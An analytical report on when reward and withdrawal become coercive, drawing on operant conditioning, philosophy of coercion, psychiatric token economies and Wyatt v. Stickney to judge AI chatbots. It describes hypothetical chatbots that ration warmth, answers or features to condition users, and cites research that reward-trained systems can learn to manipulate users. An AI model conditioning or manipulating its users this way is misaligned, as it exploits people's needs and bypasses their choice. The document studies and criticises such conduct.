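# When an AI system's rewards and refusals become coercive conditioning of its users

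## How reward and withdrawal change behaviour, and when that counts as coercion

Operant conditioning means changing how often someone does something by changing what follows it. Parents do it with praise and employers with bonuses. Psychiatric wards and prisons did it with tokens and privileges in the 1960s and 1970s. Courts, legislatures and the behaviour analysis profession then set limits on the practice. AI chatbots can do it too. They can answer warmly or coldly, praise a user, unlock a feature, cut an answer short or stop replying, and their operators can make any of these depend on how the user behaves. Much of this is harmless and some of it helps people. It becomes coercive conditioning when it withholds something the person has a right to, or cannot reasonably do without, until the person complies.

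"Reward" and "reinforcement" also have a second use in AI. Developers train many models by reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's outputs and training shifts the model towards outputs that score well. In this report, the human is the learner and the AI system gives the rewards.

However, training a chatbot with rewards can lead it to condition its users, even if nobody at the company planned this. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* that a system that learns from approval, clicks or watch time can score better by changing the people who supply them. A recommender might draw users into a long video series that they keep watching because of the hours they have already put in. A system has more opportunity to do this when training adds up its score over a longer period, since nobody becomes addicted in a single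 step. Limited data or weak training may keep a system from ever acting on this incentive.

### What can follow a behaviour

OpenStax's *6.3 Operant Conditioning* explains that in operant conditioning, a learner comes to associate a behaviour with its consequence, and a pleasant consequence makes the behaviour more likely to recur. A reinforcer is any consequence that makes the behaviour before it more frequent, while punishment makes it less frequent. "Positive" and "negative" refer to whether something is added or removed, not whether it is good or bad. The chatbot examples below are hypothetical.

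| Term | Everyday example | Chatbot example |
|---|---|---|
| Positive reinforcement: something arrives, and the behaviour increases | A child hears praise for tidying up and tidies more often | The bot responds with delight to a personal story, and the user tells more of them |
| Negative reinforcement: something unpleasant stops, and the behaviour increases | Fastening the seat belt silences the car's chime, so the driver fastens it sooner | Opening the app stops its stream of reminders, so the user opens it sooner |
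| Punishment by adding | A cook burns a hand on a pan handle and stops grabbing it bare-handed | The bot scolds a user for swearing, and the user swears less |
| Punishment by removing | A teenager loses the car keys for coming home late, and comes home on time | The bot locks image generation for a day after an insult, and the insults fall off |
| Extinction: the usual reward stops coming, and the behaviour fades | People stop putting coins into a vending machine that no longer delivers | The bot stops playing along with flirtation, and the flirtation dwindles |

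A refusal to reply can belong in either of the last two rows, and the chat log might look the same in both cases. The refusal is extinction if the bot's reactions kept the user sending insults. It is punishment by removal if the user came for help with a tax form and was rude along the way, because silence takes away the help.

How often the consequence comes also matters. According to Texas Wesleyan University's *Reinforcement Schedules*, rewarding every response produces steady behaviour during learning, but the behaviour depends on continued rewards. An intermittent schedule rewards only some responses, chosen by the number of responses on a ratio schedule or by elapsed time on an interval schedule. Both kinds can be fixed or variable. A psychology textbook from Open Textbooks for Hong Kong illustrates the fixed ratio with a salesperson who gets a bonus after selling ten products, and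 the variable ratio with a slot machine that pays out once in twenty pulls on average. A chatbot on a fixed ratio might unlock a new voice after every fifty messages. On a variable ratio, it might give an unusually tender reply to about one message in fifty, at random.

Checking the letterbox is rewarded on a fixed interval, because post arrives once a day and only the first check after delivery finds any. Checking email is rewarded on a variable interval, because a new message may arrive at any time. A chatbot uses a fixed interval when its login bonus renews at midnight, and a variable one when a surprise gift appears after an unpredictable delay and waits for the next login.

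According to Lumen Learning's *Reinforcement*, the variable ratio schedule produces the most responding of the four and resists extinction longest. So the user who hopes for a tender reply would probably keep writing for a good while after the tender replies had stopped, whereas the user who expects a new voice at message fifty would notice at that point if it didn't come.

### Tokens, and why a reward needs a lack

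A token has value only because people can exchange it for something they already want, called the back-up reinforcer. Allen and Kupfer (2023), in *Token Reinforcement*, trace the laboratory work to the 1930s, when chimpanzees at the Yerkes Primate Center earned coin-like tokens that they could exchange for food. In later experiments, rats pressed levers for marbles and pigeons pecked keys to light lamps, with the marbles and lit lamps serving as tokens. A token economy combines a list of target behaviours, the tokens people earn for them, and a menu of back-up reinforcers. The first one in a hospital ran at Anna State Hospital in Illinois.

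Allen and Kupfer distinguish three schedules in any token programme. One sets what earns a token, another sets when tokens can be exchanged, and the third sets the prices. A companion app, a chatbot product for friendship or romance, might give one point per message, open its shop only in the evening and charge 500 points for a new outfit. If the company raises the price to 1,000, users must send twice as many messages for the same outfit, although each message still earns one point. Anyone judging the programme only by its most visible rule, the point per message, would miss the change.

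Tokens can also keep motivating someone after a particular reward has stopped doing so. Behaviorist Book Club's *ABA Fundamentals* reprints the abstract of a 2018 experiment with three children with autism and developmental delays. The researchers kept raising the amount of work required for a reward until the child stopped, which they called the break point. For two of the three children it was highest with tokens, though the children tended to respond faster for snacks. The researchers then gave two of the children free access to snacks before the session. The break point fell for snacks but stayed high for tokens, and the children chose to work for leisure items instead. Two children is a very small sample, but the result fits the theory that someone tired of one reward can still save tokens for another.

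The snacks lost their force because the children had already eaten some. Rewards generally depend on deprivation, a lack that makes something worth working for. *Analyzing motivating functions of consumer behavior* gives the standard example of water, which is an effective reinforcer after a period without it and a poor one after a long drink. *Quantitative analysis of performance on a progressive-ratio schedule* measured the incentive value of food rewards in rats and found that it dropped substantially when the animals could feed freely in their home cages.

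A designer can use a lack that people already have or create a new one. Many people who open a companion app may already be short of company. A chatbot that is curt by default creates a lack of warmth, which it then occasionally relieves. On hospital wards, patients could lack food, a bed or privacy, and an American court intervened over such deprivation in *Wyatt v. Stickney*.

*Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity* reports that meta-analyses find large effects from token economies in classrooms. But an evaluation against the standards of the What Works Clearinghouse, which reviews education research, found the single-case studies too weak in method to justify calling token economies a best practice, and only 18 of 96 published articles described every main component fully enough to replicate. It would be rash to apply these effect sizes to chatbots, but the mechanism does carry over, and it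 works the same way whether or not the person had a right to the reward.

### Threats, offers and the baseline

Behaviour analysts disagree about what counts as coercion. According to *Tutorial. A Behavioral Analysis of Rationality, Nudging, and Boosting*, B. F. Skinner, the psychologist most closely associated with operant conditioning, equated the absence of control with the absence of aversive control. A programme built purely on rewards would seem to pass that test. Israel Goldiamond, another behaviour analyst, instead counted the ways a learner can obtain a critical consequence. If there are *n* ways, the learner has *n* − 1 degrees of freedom. A single way leaves zero, and *The Constructional Approach to Zoo Animal Training* treats participation on those terms as effectively coerced. A hungry animal that gets food only by performing fails Goldiamond's test even if nobody hurts it. *Rethinking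 Negative Reinforcement in Zoo Animal Welfare* adds that the single way must also have a downside for the learner.

Counting the ways a person can get something is useful for judging coercion, but it leaves out what people are entitled to. A household may be able to keep its electricity on only by paying the bill, yet few people would call the bill coercive. Philosophers writing about coercion have worked mostly on this question of entitlement.

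Robert Nozick's 1969 essay "Coercion" set the terms of the modern debate. In the simplified version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* gives, P coerces Q into not doing A when all of the following hold:

- P aims to keep Q from doing A.
- P tells Q that doing A will bring a consequence, one that makes A less attractive to Q than not doing it.
- Q finds this credible.
- Q does not do A, and part of the reason is to avoid the consequence.

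An ordinary offer can take the same form as a threat. "Your money or your life" could come from a robber or from a company selling a life-saving drug. A proposal is a threat if the option the recipient likes less is worse than a baseline, the situation the recipient would otherwise be in. A robber's victim would normally keep both wallet and health, so keeping the wallet but getting hurt is worse than the baseline, and the proposal is a threat. A travel agent's customer who declines to pay gets no holiday, but people do not normally get free holidays, so the customer is no worse off than the baseline, and the proposal is an offer.

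Whether a proposal is a threat or an offer then depends on what "normally" means. Nozick imagined a slave owner who beats a slave every day and one day proposes to skip the beating if the slave does A. Compared with what usually happens (the statistical baseline), this is an improvement and therefore an offer. Compared with what morality requires (the moral baseline), it is a threat, which is surely the right verdict. Nozick proposed using whichever baseline the recipient prefers when the two conflict. Michael Gorr let the recipient's preferences set the baseline in every case, but people would prefer free electricity, so his approach makes a utility company's ordinary warning about unpaid bills a coercive threat. Harry Frankfurt raised another objection to the statistical baseline against Nozick, which the ethics handout *Coercion* (2026) summarises. A merchant who raises prices leaves customers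 worse off than before, but has only made them a poorer offer.

Alan Wertheimer's *Coercion* (1987) is the usual starting point for people who prefer a moral baseline. On its account, a proposal is coercive only if the proposer intends, if refused, to leave the recipient worse off than the recipient *ought* to be, which often means violating a right. The recipient must also have no reasonable choice except to give in, so a wrongful but trivial threat does not qualify. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*, Wertheimer thought the choice of baseline depends on what is at issue.

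Contracts and statutes specify part of the moral baseline. For AI systems, *Beneficent Intelligence* (London and Heidari, 2023) proposes a basic social minimum, which is each person's claim to function above a threshold in several distinct spheres of life. The paper treats respect for such entitlements as a condition on any AI system that is supposed to assist people.

Other philosophers define coercion without any moral premise. They point out that a police officer's "drop the gun or I will shoot" looks as coercive as a robber's threat, although only the robber is in the wrong. But as Kiener observes in *Coercion*, defenders of this position often admit they cannot directly explain when coercion makes consent invalid. That is a serious weakness here, because much of the debate is about whether a user's or a patient's agreement is valid.

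### Whether an offer can coerce

Most theorists say that only threats coerce. The dissenters matter for this subject, since reward programmes consist largely of offers.

David Zimmerman imagines an island where a destitute person can earn a pittance from the only employer. If the employer has been stopping people from building boats, Zimmerman considers the job offer coercive, because it should be compared with the life the worker could have had without that interference. Joel Feinberg argues that an offer can be coercive even if the person making it did not cause the predicament. In his example, a millionaire offers to pay for life-saving treatment for a poor woman's child if she has sex with him. He did not make the child ill, but she "has no choice". Joan McGregor focuses on bargaining power. In her view, the stronger party coerces by taking advantage of someone who depends on it and whose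 life, health or security it can affect.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the dispute with Zimmerman may be partly verbal. One can say that blocking the boats is coercion, and that driving a hard bargain with someone whose plight the proposer did not cause is exploitation. This seems a sensible way to distinguish the two terms, but the underlying difference remains. A company that isolates its users and then sells them companionship has done something that a company serving already lonely people has not. Feinberg and McGregor would still ask how badly the lonely people need that companionship. The second half of the definition of coercive conditioning, "cannot reasonably do without", allows for this concern. A reader who thinks that only threats coerce can read that half as covering exploitation.

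### Coercion and manipulation

Coercion narrows a person's options, whereas manipulation leaves them intact but impairs how the person chooses. In Joseph Raz's words, manipulation "perverts the way that person reaches decisions". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) groups accounts of manipulation into three rough categories: influence that bypasses reason, trickery, and pressure that falls short of coercion. The third category blurs Raz's distinction, because pressure can make an option awkward to take without removing it. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a patient who is not convinced that a drug is the best course but takes it because the doctor has made clear that refusal would be upsetting.

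A chatbot that turns cold when a user disagrees resembles that doctor. Most philosophers of coercion would exclude it from their subject, because they set aside mere disapproval and emotional manipulation from the start. Writers in this literature often group conditioning with hypnosis and subliminal advertising as ways of bypassing reason, but according to the encyclopedia, popular accounts almost certainly exaggerate how well such techniques work. Someone who collects points for an outfit usually knows that the points are an incentive.

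Some work on software defines coercion much more broadly. *An Analysis of the Interaction Between Intelligent Software Agents and Human Users* defines it as denying access to certain actions or imposing conditions on them, and gives a promotional video that the user cannot skip as a mild example. This definition has no baseline, so it makes every paywall coercive. It may be a reasonable way to list a program's means of control, but it can't distinguish a price from a threat.

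### A worked example: "polite users get full answers"

Suppose a chatbot's operator announces that polite users get full answers. Under this rule, rude users get short ones. Users prefer full answers, so the short answer for rudeness is the outcome to compare with the baseline.

Suppose an AI system gives full answers to polite users and short answers to rude ones. If the service is free and its terms promise short answers, with full ones as an extra, the rule is an offer, because rude users still get what they were promised. If users pay a monthly fee for full answers, the rule is a threat, because it takes away something the operator already owes them. The same rule might increase politeness equally in both cases.

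Past practice is a poor guide to whether a proposal is an offer or a threat. An operator that has given paying subscribers short answers for a year, in breach of contract, might now propose to give the polite ones what they paid for. This improves on past practice but is still a threat, for the same reason as in Nozick's slave case, though almost nothing is at stake. A free service that used to give everyone full answers and now asks for courtesy may only be doing what Frankfurt's merchant does when he raises a price. The case is less clear if people have come to rely on the free answers for their work. If the operator gives polite users a bonus and also gives rude users less than the terms promise, the rule combines an offer with a threat (philosophers call this a "throffer"), and on the two-branch analysis it counts as a threat.

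Even the threat to the paying subscriber is probably not coercion on Wertheimer's test, because the subscriber can complain, cancel or go to a competitor. But if a benefits office made the same chatbot the only way to find out why a rent payment had stopped, the claimant would have a right to the answer and nowhere else to get it. That would meet both parts of the test, however small the courtesy required. It would be worse still if the software classified blunt phrasing in a second language as rude, since the claimant might then be unable to comply.

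All this assumes that the operator announces the rule. If it doesn't, Nozick's conditions for coercion fail, because the operator has communicated nothing about the rule to users. Users may still become more polite as politeness gets them better answers. A hidden rule is closer to manipulation, on accounts that define manipulation as covert influence, and secrecy hardly makes it more acceptable. It is wrong partly because users cannot object to a condition they don't know about.

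### Six questions to ask of each case

The questions below come from the cases that follow them, four from the history of behaviour modification and six from AI. The theories above help explain why the answers matter, but no single theory leads to all of the questions.

1. Baseline: what did the person have a right to anyway, whatever they did?
2. Deprivation: what did the programme withhold, and did its designers find the lack or create it?
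3. Whose goal: did the target behaviour serve the person, the institution or company, or someone else? With AI there may be a further possibility, that training produced a goal nobody chose.
4. Consent: did the person agree, knowing the rule? Where someone could not give legal consent, did they show assent, a continuing willingness to take part, in words or conduct?
5. Exit: could the person leave, and what would they lose by leaving, including any tokens they had saved?
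6. Review: who outside the programme could examine it, hear a complaint and change the terms?

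## The token economy at Anna State Hospital

In 1961 two psychologists, Teodoro Ayllon and Nathan Azrin, set up a token economy on a women's ward of Anna State Hospital, a public psychiatric hospital in Illinois. The ward held about 45 patients with chronic psychosis, whose median age was about 50 and whose median stay in hospital was about 16 years. According to *The Use of Variable Ratio Reinforcement in a Token Program* (Prosser, 1974), the typical long-stay ward of the period in effect rewarded patients for doing little or nothing, which could itself make their behaviour abnormal. Ayllon and Azrin wanted to reverse this by getting patients to do more and to look after their appearance.

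Patients earned tokens for self-care, such as bathing, brushing their teeth and making their beds, and for hospital jobs such as serving meals, cleaning and laundry. Ayllon and Azrin (1965), in *The measurement and reinforcement of behavior of psychotics*, set objective criteria for each task so that ward attendants could run the programme without a psychologist present. This kept costs low, which is one reason other hospitals copied the programme.

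### What the tokens bought

The designer of a token economy has to know what people want, and these patients seemed to want very little. Ayllon and Azrin relied on the psychologist David Premack's principle that if people freely do one thing more often than another, access to the frequent activity can reinforce the rarer one. Parents apply the Premack principle when they allow television after homework. Many patients on the ward were withdrawn, and the principle let staff find rewards by watching what patients did instead of asking them.

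Staff noticed that some patients hoarded things under their mattresses to keep them from other patients and staff, so the programme let patients use tokens to buy keys to a locked cabinet. Other patients kept hiding in corners of the ward for privacy, so the programme sold the use of a portable screen to put in front of the bed, or of a bedroom with a door. Some patients often went to see the social worker or the psychologist, so it sold those appointments too. *Of Rights and Reinforcers* (Wexler, 1974) lists the other things patients could get only if they had enough tokens: permission to walk in the grounds, supervised walks, religious services, a personal chair, writing materials, films, television and goods from the hospital shop.

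A locked cabinet is a better place to keep things than a mattress, so it looks like an offer compared with the ward as it had been, but more like a threat measured against the moral baseline of what the hospital owed its patients. A hospital surely owes people who live in it for 16 years at least somewhere to keep their things and somewhere to be alone, and the patients' hiding was good evidence that this ward provided neither. Ayllon and Azrin did not create that lack, but their programme depended on it.

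Making patients earn appointments with a psychologist is harder to defend, because providing them is part of a psychiatric hospital's purpose. Wexler, a law professor, complained that therapists who promoted reward programmes as free of punishment tended not to mention the deprivation those programmes relied on.

### The reversal experiments

Ayllon and Azrin tested the programme in six experiments. They rewarded a behaviour, stopped rewarding it, and then started again, so that each patient served as her own comparison. If work falls when the reward stops and recovers when it returns, a general improvement in the patients' health is unlikely to explain the change.

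The most informative experiments kept the tokens but removed the requirement to work for them. When patients received their tokens before the day's work, whether or not they then did it, they stopped turning up. Work on the ward also fell to near zero when tokens no longer depended on it. Patients were no poorer in these phases than before, so the requirement had kept them working.

In another experiment, Ayllon and Azrin abolished tokens and made everything the tokens had bought freely available. Ten of 36 patients kept working, though less than before. Prosser mentions that they may have been working for the company of the attendants. In the remaining experiments, patients took jobs they disliked when those jobs earned tokens, and they chose between jobs according to the relative pay. Staff could set the terms equally well in speech or in writing. When Ayllon and Azrin restored the original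 arrangement, work recovered almost at once.

Staff gave patients new instructions before each phase, and Alan Kazdin, a psychologist who reviewed this research several times, pointed out that these may account for some of the rapid changes. In an earlier experiment, Ayllon and Azrin tried to get 18 women to pick up a knife, fork and spoon before entering the cafeteria. The women did so between 40 and 70 per cent of the time when they were only given instructions, and between 90 and 100 per cent of the time when they were also given extra food. Instructions can therefore change behaviour considerably, but they seem unlikely to explain a fall to near zero.

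The second complication, which matters more for judging the programme's purpose, is that self-care hardly responded to the tokens in the experiment on ward jobs. Patients went on looking after themselves when the tokens stopped depending on it, presumably because they had reasons of their own. A later programme elsewhere, with 52 patients, did change self-care by changing what it earned, but only slightly. At Anna, tokens controlled patients' work more clearly than any other behaviour.

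### From bed screens to meals

Eight of the 44 patients who took part did not respond at all. Ayllon and Azrin suggested that these women might be too apathetic for any of the rewards on offer to motivate them. The only things they did often were eating and sleeping, so by the Premack principle, food and sleep were the rewards most likely to work. Ayllon and Azrin suggested that future programmes might have to control access to meals and beds.

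Ayllon had already used food as a reward. In 1962 he and Eric Haughton reported experiments in which patients had to drop a coin into a can to enter the dining room. Later, two patients had to press two buttons at the same time to get the coin. The patients talked to each other more as they worked out what to do. This was arguably good for them, and the method understandably appealed to people who had watched the same patients sit in silence for years.

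Several programmes did put meals and beds on sale. The best documented is Patton State Hospital in California. Wexler treats such programmes as having followed Ayllon and Azrin's advice, although a nursing journal was already describing Patton's practice in 1966, so it may have developed independently. New patients at Patton joined an "orientation group", from which they could progress to a middle group and then to one for people ready to leave. A psychiatric technician at the hospital described the orientation group's conditions:

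- The dormitory met the state's bare minimum standards and had no curtains or bedspreads.
- Patients ate at a crowded table from sectioned plastic dishes, with a large spoon as their only utensil.
- They could not wear their own clothes or leave the hospital grounds, and the hospital limited their visitors.
- They paid for meals, beds, toilet articles and clothes with tokens. A meal cost one token, and so did permission to go to bed.

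The designers of Patton's program went further than Anna's by deliberately making the first stage unpleasant, so that patients would work their way out of it.

In the technician's account, patients easily earned "the few tokens necessary for bare subsistence". This made the rule less harsh, since most of them presumably ate. But requiring only a few tokens helps least the patients who respond to nothing, and they were the reason for proposing food as a reward. When the programme began, patients told the nurses that the state had an obligation to feed them and that keeping them out of the dining room was illegal. Since they objected to the rule itself, they can hardly have assented to it, and they had nowhere else to eat. Making meals depend on tokens fits the definition of coercive conditioning more clearly than anything Anna sold. The patients' view of the law was also plausible. In 1972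 a federal court in *Wyatt v. Stickney* declared adequate meals, a comfortable bed and privacy to be constitutional rights of patients in Alabama.

Richmond State Hospital in Indiana applied a similar scheme to people with alcoholism who had been committed by a civil court but were not psychotic. Before the scheme, such patients moved to an open ward with all privileges after about a week. Under the scheme, they had to buy their room and board and work their way up through two closed wards. Even the statistical baseline counts against this programme, because the hospital took away what patients had been getting and made them buy it back. Some token programmes elsewhere released patients only after they had complied enough to collect a set number of points.

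Outside review was thin. As late as 1974, Wexler could find no specific body of law on token economies, only analogies and trends.

### Treatment or unpaid labour

Critics said that the hospital used therapy as an excuse to save on labour by paying patients in tokens to do chores. Defenders replied that these patients had few skills and poor prospects, and that even menial work could train them for something better than the back ward. The same job could both save on labour and train the patient, so the dispute is hard to settle from the list of chores.

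Some of the evidence supports the critics. Ayllon and Azrin described their target behaviours as "necessary and/or useful for the patient to function in the hospital environment", but a patient could get better at functioning in a hospital without getting closer to leaving it. Tokens had a large effect on whether patients did the work the hospital needed and little effect on self-care, which patients would need anywhere. Wexler also cites a 1972 review of psychiatric rehabilitation that cast considerable doubt on whether traditional work therapy helped patients.

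Patients' later outcomes give the training argument some support. Lloyd and Abel (1970), in *Performance on a token economy psychiatric ward*, followed 52 patients with chronic schizophrenia on another ward. After two years, 13 had been discharged, 6 had become hospital employees, 12 had earned many privileges, 12 had earned very few, and 9 had been removed from the ward. The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show how many would have left anyway. The six employees are also mixed evidence, since they had real jobs, but at the hospital that had trained them.

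A change in the pay rules at Patton is just as ambiguous. Some patients there worked so much that staff switched them to a variable ratio schedule and sometimes gave friendly praise instead of tokens. The staff member who described the change welcomed it as a way to wean patients off tokens, but it also cut patients' pay because they worked hard. To tell which description fits better, one could check whether the patients later needed less supervision or left the hospital, or just did the same chores for fewer tokens.

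### Whether the gains lasted

Token economies spread quickly. By the end of 1969, Veterans Administration hospitals, which treat former American military personnel, ran 27 of them with 937 patients. In *The Token Economy*, Liberman (2000) counts 110 programmes across the United States and Western Europe at their height.

In 1966 Halmuth Schaefer and Patrick Martin reported one of the better early tests, carried out at Patton. They randomly assigned patients to earn tokens for hygiene, social contact and work, or to a control group. The control patients lived on the same ward and also received tokens and praise, but their tokens did not depend on those behaviours. After three months the nurses rated the first group as markedly less apathetic. This is fairly strong evidence that making tokens depend on behaviour helped patients as well as the hospital. The study did not vary what the tokens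 could buy, so it does not show whether meals had to be among the things for sale.

Kazdin and Richard Bootzin reviewed the field in 1972 and found that token economies generally changed behaviour while they ran. They found little evidence that the changes carried over to places without tokens, a serious gap for a programme meant to prepare people for life outside. In *The Token Economy: A Decade Later* (1982), Kazdin reported progress but still listed lasting effects among the problems to solve. Prosser tried variable ratio schedules as a remedy with 36 male patients at Sunnyside Hospital in New Zealand, who earned tokens for speaking up in a weekly quiz. The results gave some support to the expectation that the behaviour would persist after the tokens stopped.

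In 1977, Gordon Paul and Robert Lentz made the strongest case that token economies have lasting benefits. They compared three groups of 28 long-term patients. One group lived in a token economy combined with structured teaching. Another received milieu therapy, in which patients and staff run the ward as a community and patients take responsibility through group decisions. The third had ordinary hospital care. Macmillan's *Institutional Care Takes a Turn for the Better* reports that 98 per cent of the token group had left hospital after four and a half years, compared with 71 per cent for milieu therapy and 45 per cent for ordinary care. Most of those released from the token programme went to sheltered accommodation rather than living independently, and the teaching may explain some of the benefit. But hospitals had more or less given up on these patients, and a gap of 27 percentage points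 over another intensive treatment is large.

Later reviewers were more cautious. *Token economy for schizophrenia* (McMonagle and Sultana, 2000), a Cochrane systematic review, found only three randomised trials that met its criteria, with 110 participants in total. None gave usable data on the target behaviours. One trial with 40 people found fewer negative symptoms, such as apathy and withdrawal, after three months. The reviewers could not tell whether the improvement was repeatable, large enough to matter to patients, or likely to outlast the programme. The classroom studies summarised in *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity* are more numerous, but their results cannot resolve this uncertainty about long-stay patients.

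By then most hospital programmes had ended. Liberman blames professional resistance, cost, the difficulty of keeping staff consistent, and the closure of long-stay wards, since tokens were hard to use in the community. He does not mention patients' rights, although in the 1970s many behaviour therapists had expected them to be the main obstacle. They argued that apathetic patients would work only for basic things, and that if the law made these free, patients would keep all their rights and stagnate on the back wards.

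The eight unresponsive women at Anna are the best evidence for that argument, but none of the experiments described here compared a programme that sold necessities with one that sold only extras. PORT, an American treatment guideline for schizophrenia, still recommends token economies to improve hygiene, social contact and other basic skills in long-term inpatients. According to *Empirically Based Psychosocial Therapies for Schizophrenia*, for these programmes to succeed, staff should avoid punishing consequences and patients should have access to basic amenities.

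## Wyatt v. Stickney and the right to food, a bed and privacy

In October 1970, guardians of patients at Bryce Hospital, a state psychiatric hospital in Tuscaloosa, Alabama, brought a class action against the officials who ran the state's mental health system. The named plaintiff, Ricky Wyatt, sued through his aunt, and the first defendant was Stonewall Stickney, the state's mental health commissioner. The plaintiffs also included some employees of the Alabama Mental Health Board, according to *Wyatt v. Stickney* (U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Alabama, 1971). Although the dispute was not about token programmes, the case became the main legal obstacle to those like Patton's, which sold patients their meals and beds.

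### From treatment to furniture

Alabama had confined the patients in the class against their will on the theory that they needed treatment, not because of crimes that would justify locking them up. Judge Frank Johnson reasoned that confining people for their own good and then not treating them violates due process. In March 1971 he held that the patients had a constitutional right to individual treatment that gave them a realistic chance of being cured or improving. A lack of money did not excuse Alabama from providing it.

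Johnson gave the state six months to improve Bryce. In December 1971 he found that it still lacked a humane environment, enough qualified staff and individual treatment plans. He thought some of the conditions were making patients worse, including unpaid work with no therapeutic purpose and a complete lack of privacy. If living conditions can undo treatment, a right to treatment has to cover them too, including things like curtains and lockers.

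Johnson then heard evidence from leading mental health experts, and the parties agreed on many of the conditions. According to the Encyclopedia of Alabama's *Wyatt v. Stickney*, Johnson also drew on guidelines that Stickney had written. His order, the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Alabama's *Wyatt v. Stickney* (1972), contains 35 numbered standards for Bryce and for Searcy, another state hospital. Johnson called them minimums and urged the state to exceed them. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse records that he issued a companion order for people with intellectual disabilities on the same day.

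These are the standards that matter most for reward programmes:

| Subject | What every patient was to have | Limits the order allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Meals | "Satisfying" menus that met the national recommended dietary allowances | Staff could not deny an adequate diet as punishment |
| Bed and storage | A comfortable bed with clean linen, a closet or locker, a chair and a bedside table | None stated |
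| Privacy | Screens or curtains in shared rooms, with at most six people to a room | None stated |
| Clothing and possessions | The patient's own, with clothes from the hospital for anyone who lacked them | A professional could exclude items that were dangerous or did not suit the treatment |
| Visitors and telephone | The same access as patients at other public hospitals | A professional could restrict access by written order, but not visits from lawyers or private doctors |
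| Religion | Worship for anyone who wanted it | Staff could not coerce anyone into it |
| Exercise and fresh air | Exercise several times a week, and regular time outdoors | Medical reasons, for time outdoors |
| Freedom of movement | The least restrictive conditions "necessary to achieve the purposes of commitment" | Whatever those purposes require |

Johnson also barred the hospital from requiring patients to do the jobs that kept it running, or from making privileges or release depend on those jobs. Patients could volunteer for them at the federal minimum wage, and the hospital could not put those wages toward the cost of the patient's stay. Staff could require therapeutic tasks that did not maintain the hospital, if a professional had approved them as part of the patient's treatment plan. They could also require personal housekeeping, such as making one's own bed.

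These rules make the dispute over whether ward jobs were treatment or cheap labour much less important, because the hospital had to pay a wage to any patient whose work saved it a salary, even if the work was also good for the patient.

Johnson appointed a seven-member human rights committee for each hospital. The committees reviewed all research proposals and rehabilitation programmes and helped patients who thought the hospital had violated their rights. The hospitals had to give every new patient a written copy of the standards and post one on each ward.

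### Why a right to a bed rules out selling it

Johnson did not rule on a token economy, and none seems to have been running at the Alabama hospitals. In 1974 Wexler knew of only one lawsuit specifically about a reward programme, and it concerned a federal prison. The bar on selling meals and beds is therefore an inference from the standards, though a simple one. Staff can sell a bed for a token only if they are willing to withhold it from a patient who has none. If every patient has a right to a bed, staff may not withhold it, and patients have no reason to spend tokens on one.

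Wexler (1973), in *Token and taboo*, expected judges and legislators to be more sympathetic to patients than to prisoners, because patients faced no law-and-order backlash. He found that *Wyatt* guaranteed much of what hospitals had been exchanging for tokens. Patients at Anna State Hospital would get screens and lockers without tokens, and patients at Patton State Hospital would get meals and beds without them.

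A later court might have avoided this result in two ways. It could have limited the rights to hospitals without a reward programme, since *Wyatt* did not involve one. Wexler thought this possible but unlikely, and pointed out that legislatures were starting to write the same rights into statutes, which leave less room for reinterpretation. The court could also have relied on the words "necessary to achieve the purposes of commitment" and accepted a therapist's argument that patients are in hospital to be treated, that earning their walks in the grounds is the treatment, and that free walks are therefore not required. Wexler considered this a distortion of an earlier federal ruling, *Covington v. Harris*, which courts had read as giving an open ward to any patient who could manage one.

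The standard on clothing and possessions has a similar weakness, because a professional could decide that a patient's own clothes do not suit a treatment in which the patient must earn them. The standards on meals, beds and screens contain no such exception.

Apart from its rules on labour, the order left professionals to choose which behaviours a programme would train. Wexler noticed this gap and illustrated it with a law that Brazilian officials were reportedly considering, which would keep young offenders in custody until they could read to an acceptable level. Reading is surely a better goal for them than mopping floors, but that does not by itself justify holding them until they learn.

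### Soft-boiled eggs and blended dinners

Wexler thought hospitals could still run reward programmes after *Wyatt* by offering extras above what he called the "Wyatt baseline", such as additional money or goods from mail-order catalogues. A reward works only if patients lack what it offers, but it does not have to be something basic.

Wexler was especially interested in individual tastes. Studies had found long-term patients who would work for the chance to feed kittens, or to eat soft-boiled eggs rather than hard-boiled ones. Rewards like these almost never conflict with patients' rights, because the rights in constitutions and statutes belong to everyone and don't cover one person's particular tastes. Finding such rewards takes more effort than withholding meals. Wexler thought that behaviour therapists had never had to make that effort, and that *Wyatt* might force them to.

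Rewards above the minimum also make consent much simpler. A hospital can offer a patient an egg for attending a class without getting formal consent, since the patient can ignore the offer and lose nothing. Wexler added that a patient who turned it down would struggle to claim that the hospital had denied treatment, unless the programme was plainly unsuitable. In the philosophers' terms, these rewards are offers, because refusing them leaves the patient at the baseline.

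Wexler wanted legislatures to remove legal obstacles to some strong rewards. He suggested conjugal visits, and cigarettes for young offenders who already smoked, though a reward like cigarettes can respect someone's rights and still be bad for them.

One therapist, who had previously made patients earn their meals, found another way to comply with *Wyatt*. He offered every patient free, nutritious food, but he put all the courses through a blender together. Patients who wanted their meals unblended still paid in tokens.

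Johnson had required menus to be satisfying as well as nutritionally adequate, so it is hard to believe that he would have accepted the blended dinner. (Wexler does not say where the therapist worked, so the order may not have bound him.) The dinner would have met a right to nutrients alone, because it contained the same ones as the ordinary dinner. The kitchen had already cooked a normal meal, and the therapist made an extra effort to spoil it. The same tactic works against any minimum that lists contents but leaves out quality. When patients can buy a better version with tokens, whoever runs the programme gains by making the free version worse, because a token then buys a bigger improvement.

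A sounder test is to ask what the hospital would serve if it were not trying to motivate anyone. Then the normal dinner is the baseline, and the blended one is a penalty for having no tokens. An egg cooked to order is a reward, because the kitchen would not otherwise have provided it.

### The woman who worked for a private room

The case of LM, a patient at Nevada State Hospital, best supports the therapists who doubted that extras would be enough. Wexler retells it from a 1973 report.

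LM was 33, extremely obese, and in hospital for the third time with severe psychotic depression. She and her therapist believed that her weight was the main cause of her feelings of worthlessness and difficulties with other people. She had never managed to keep to a diet, and conventional therapy had helped neither her weight nor her depression. She slept in a bare dormitory with five other women, and had told staff that undressing in front of the others was the most excruciating moment of her day. Six months into her stay, she and her therapist agreed that she would earn tokens by losing weight and could spend them only on renting a private room.

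She lost a great deal of weight and kept it off, her depression lifted, and she left the hospital. Under *Wyatt* she would have had a curtain from the start, and would presumably have been less desperate for the room. If the curtain had prevented her recovery, it would not have been worth having.

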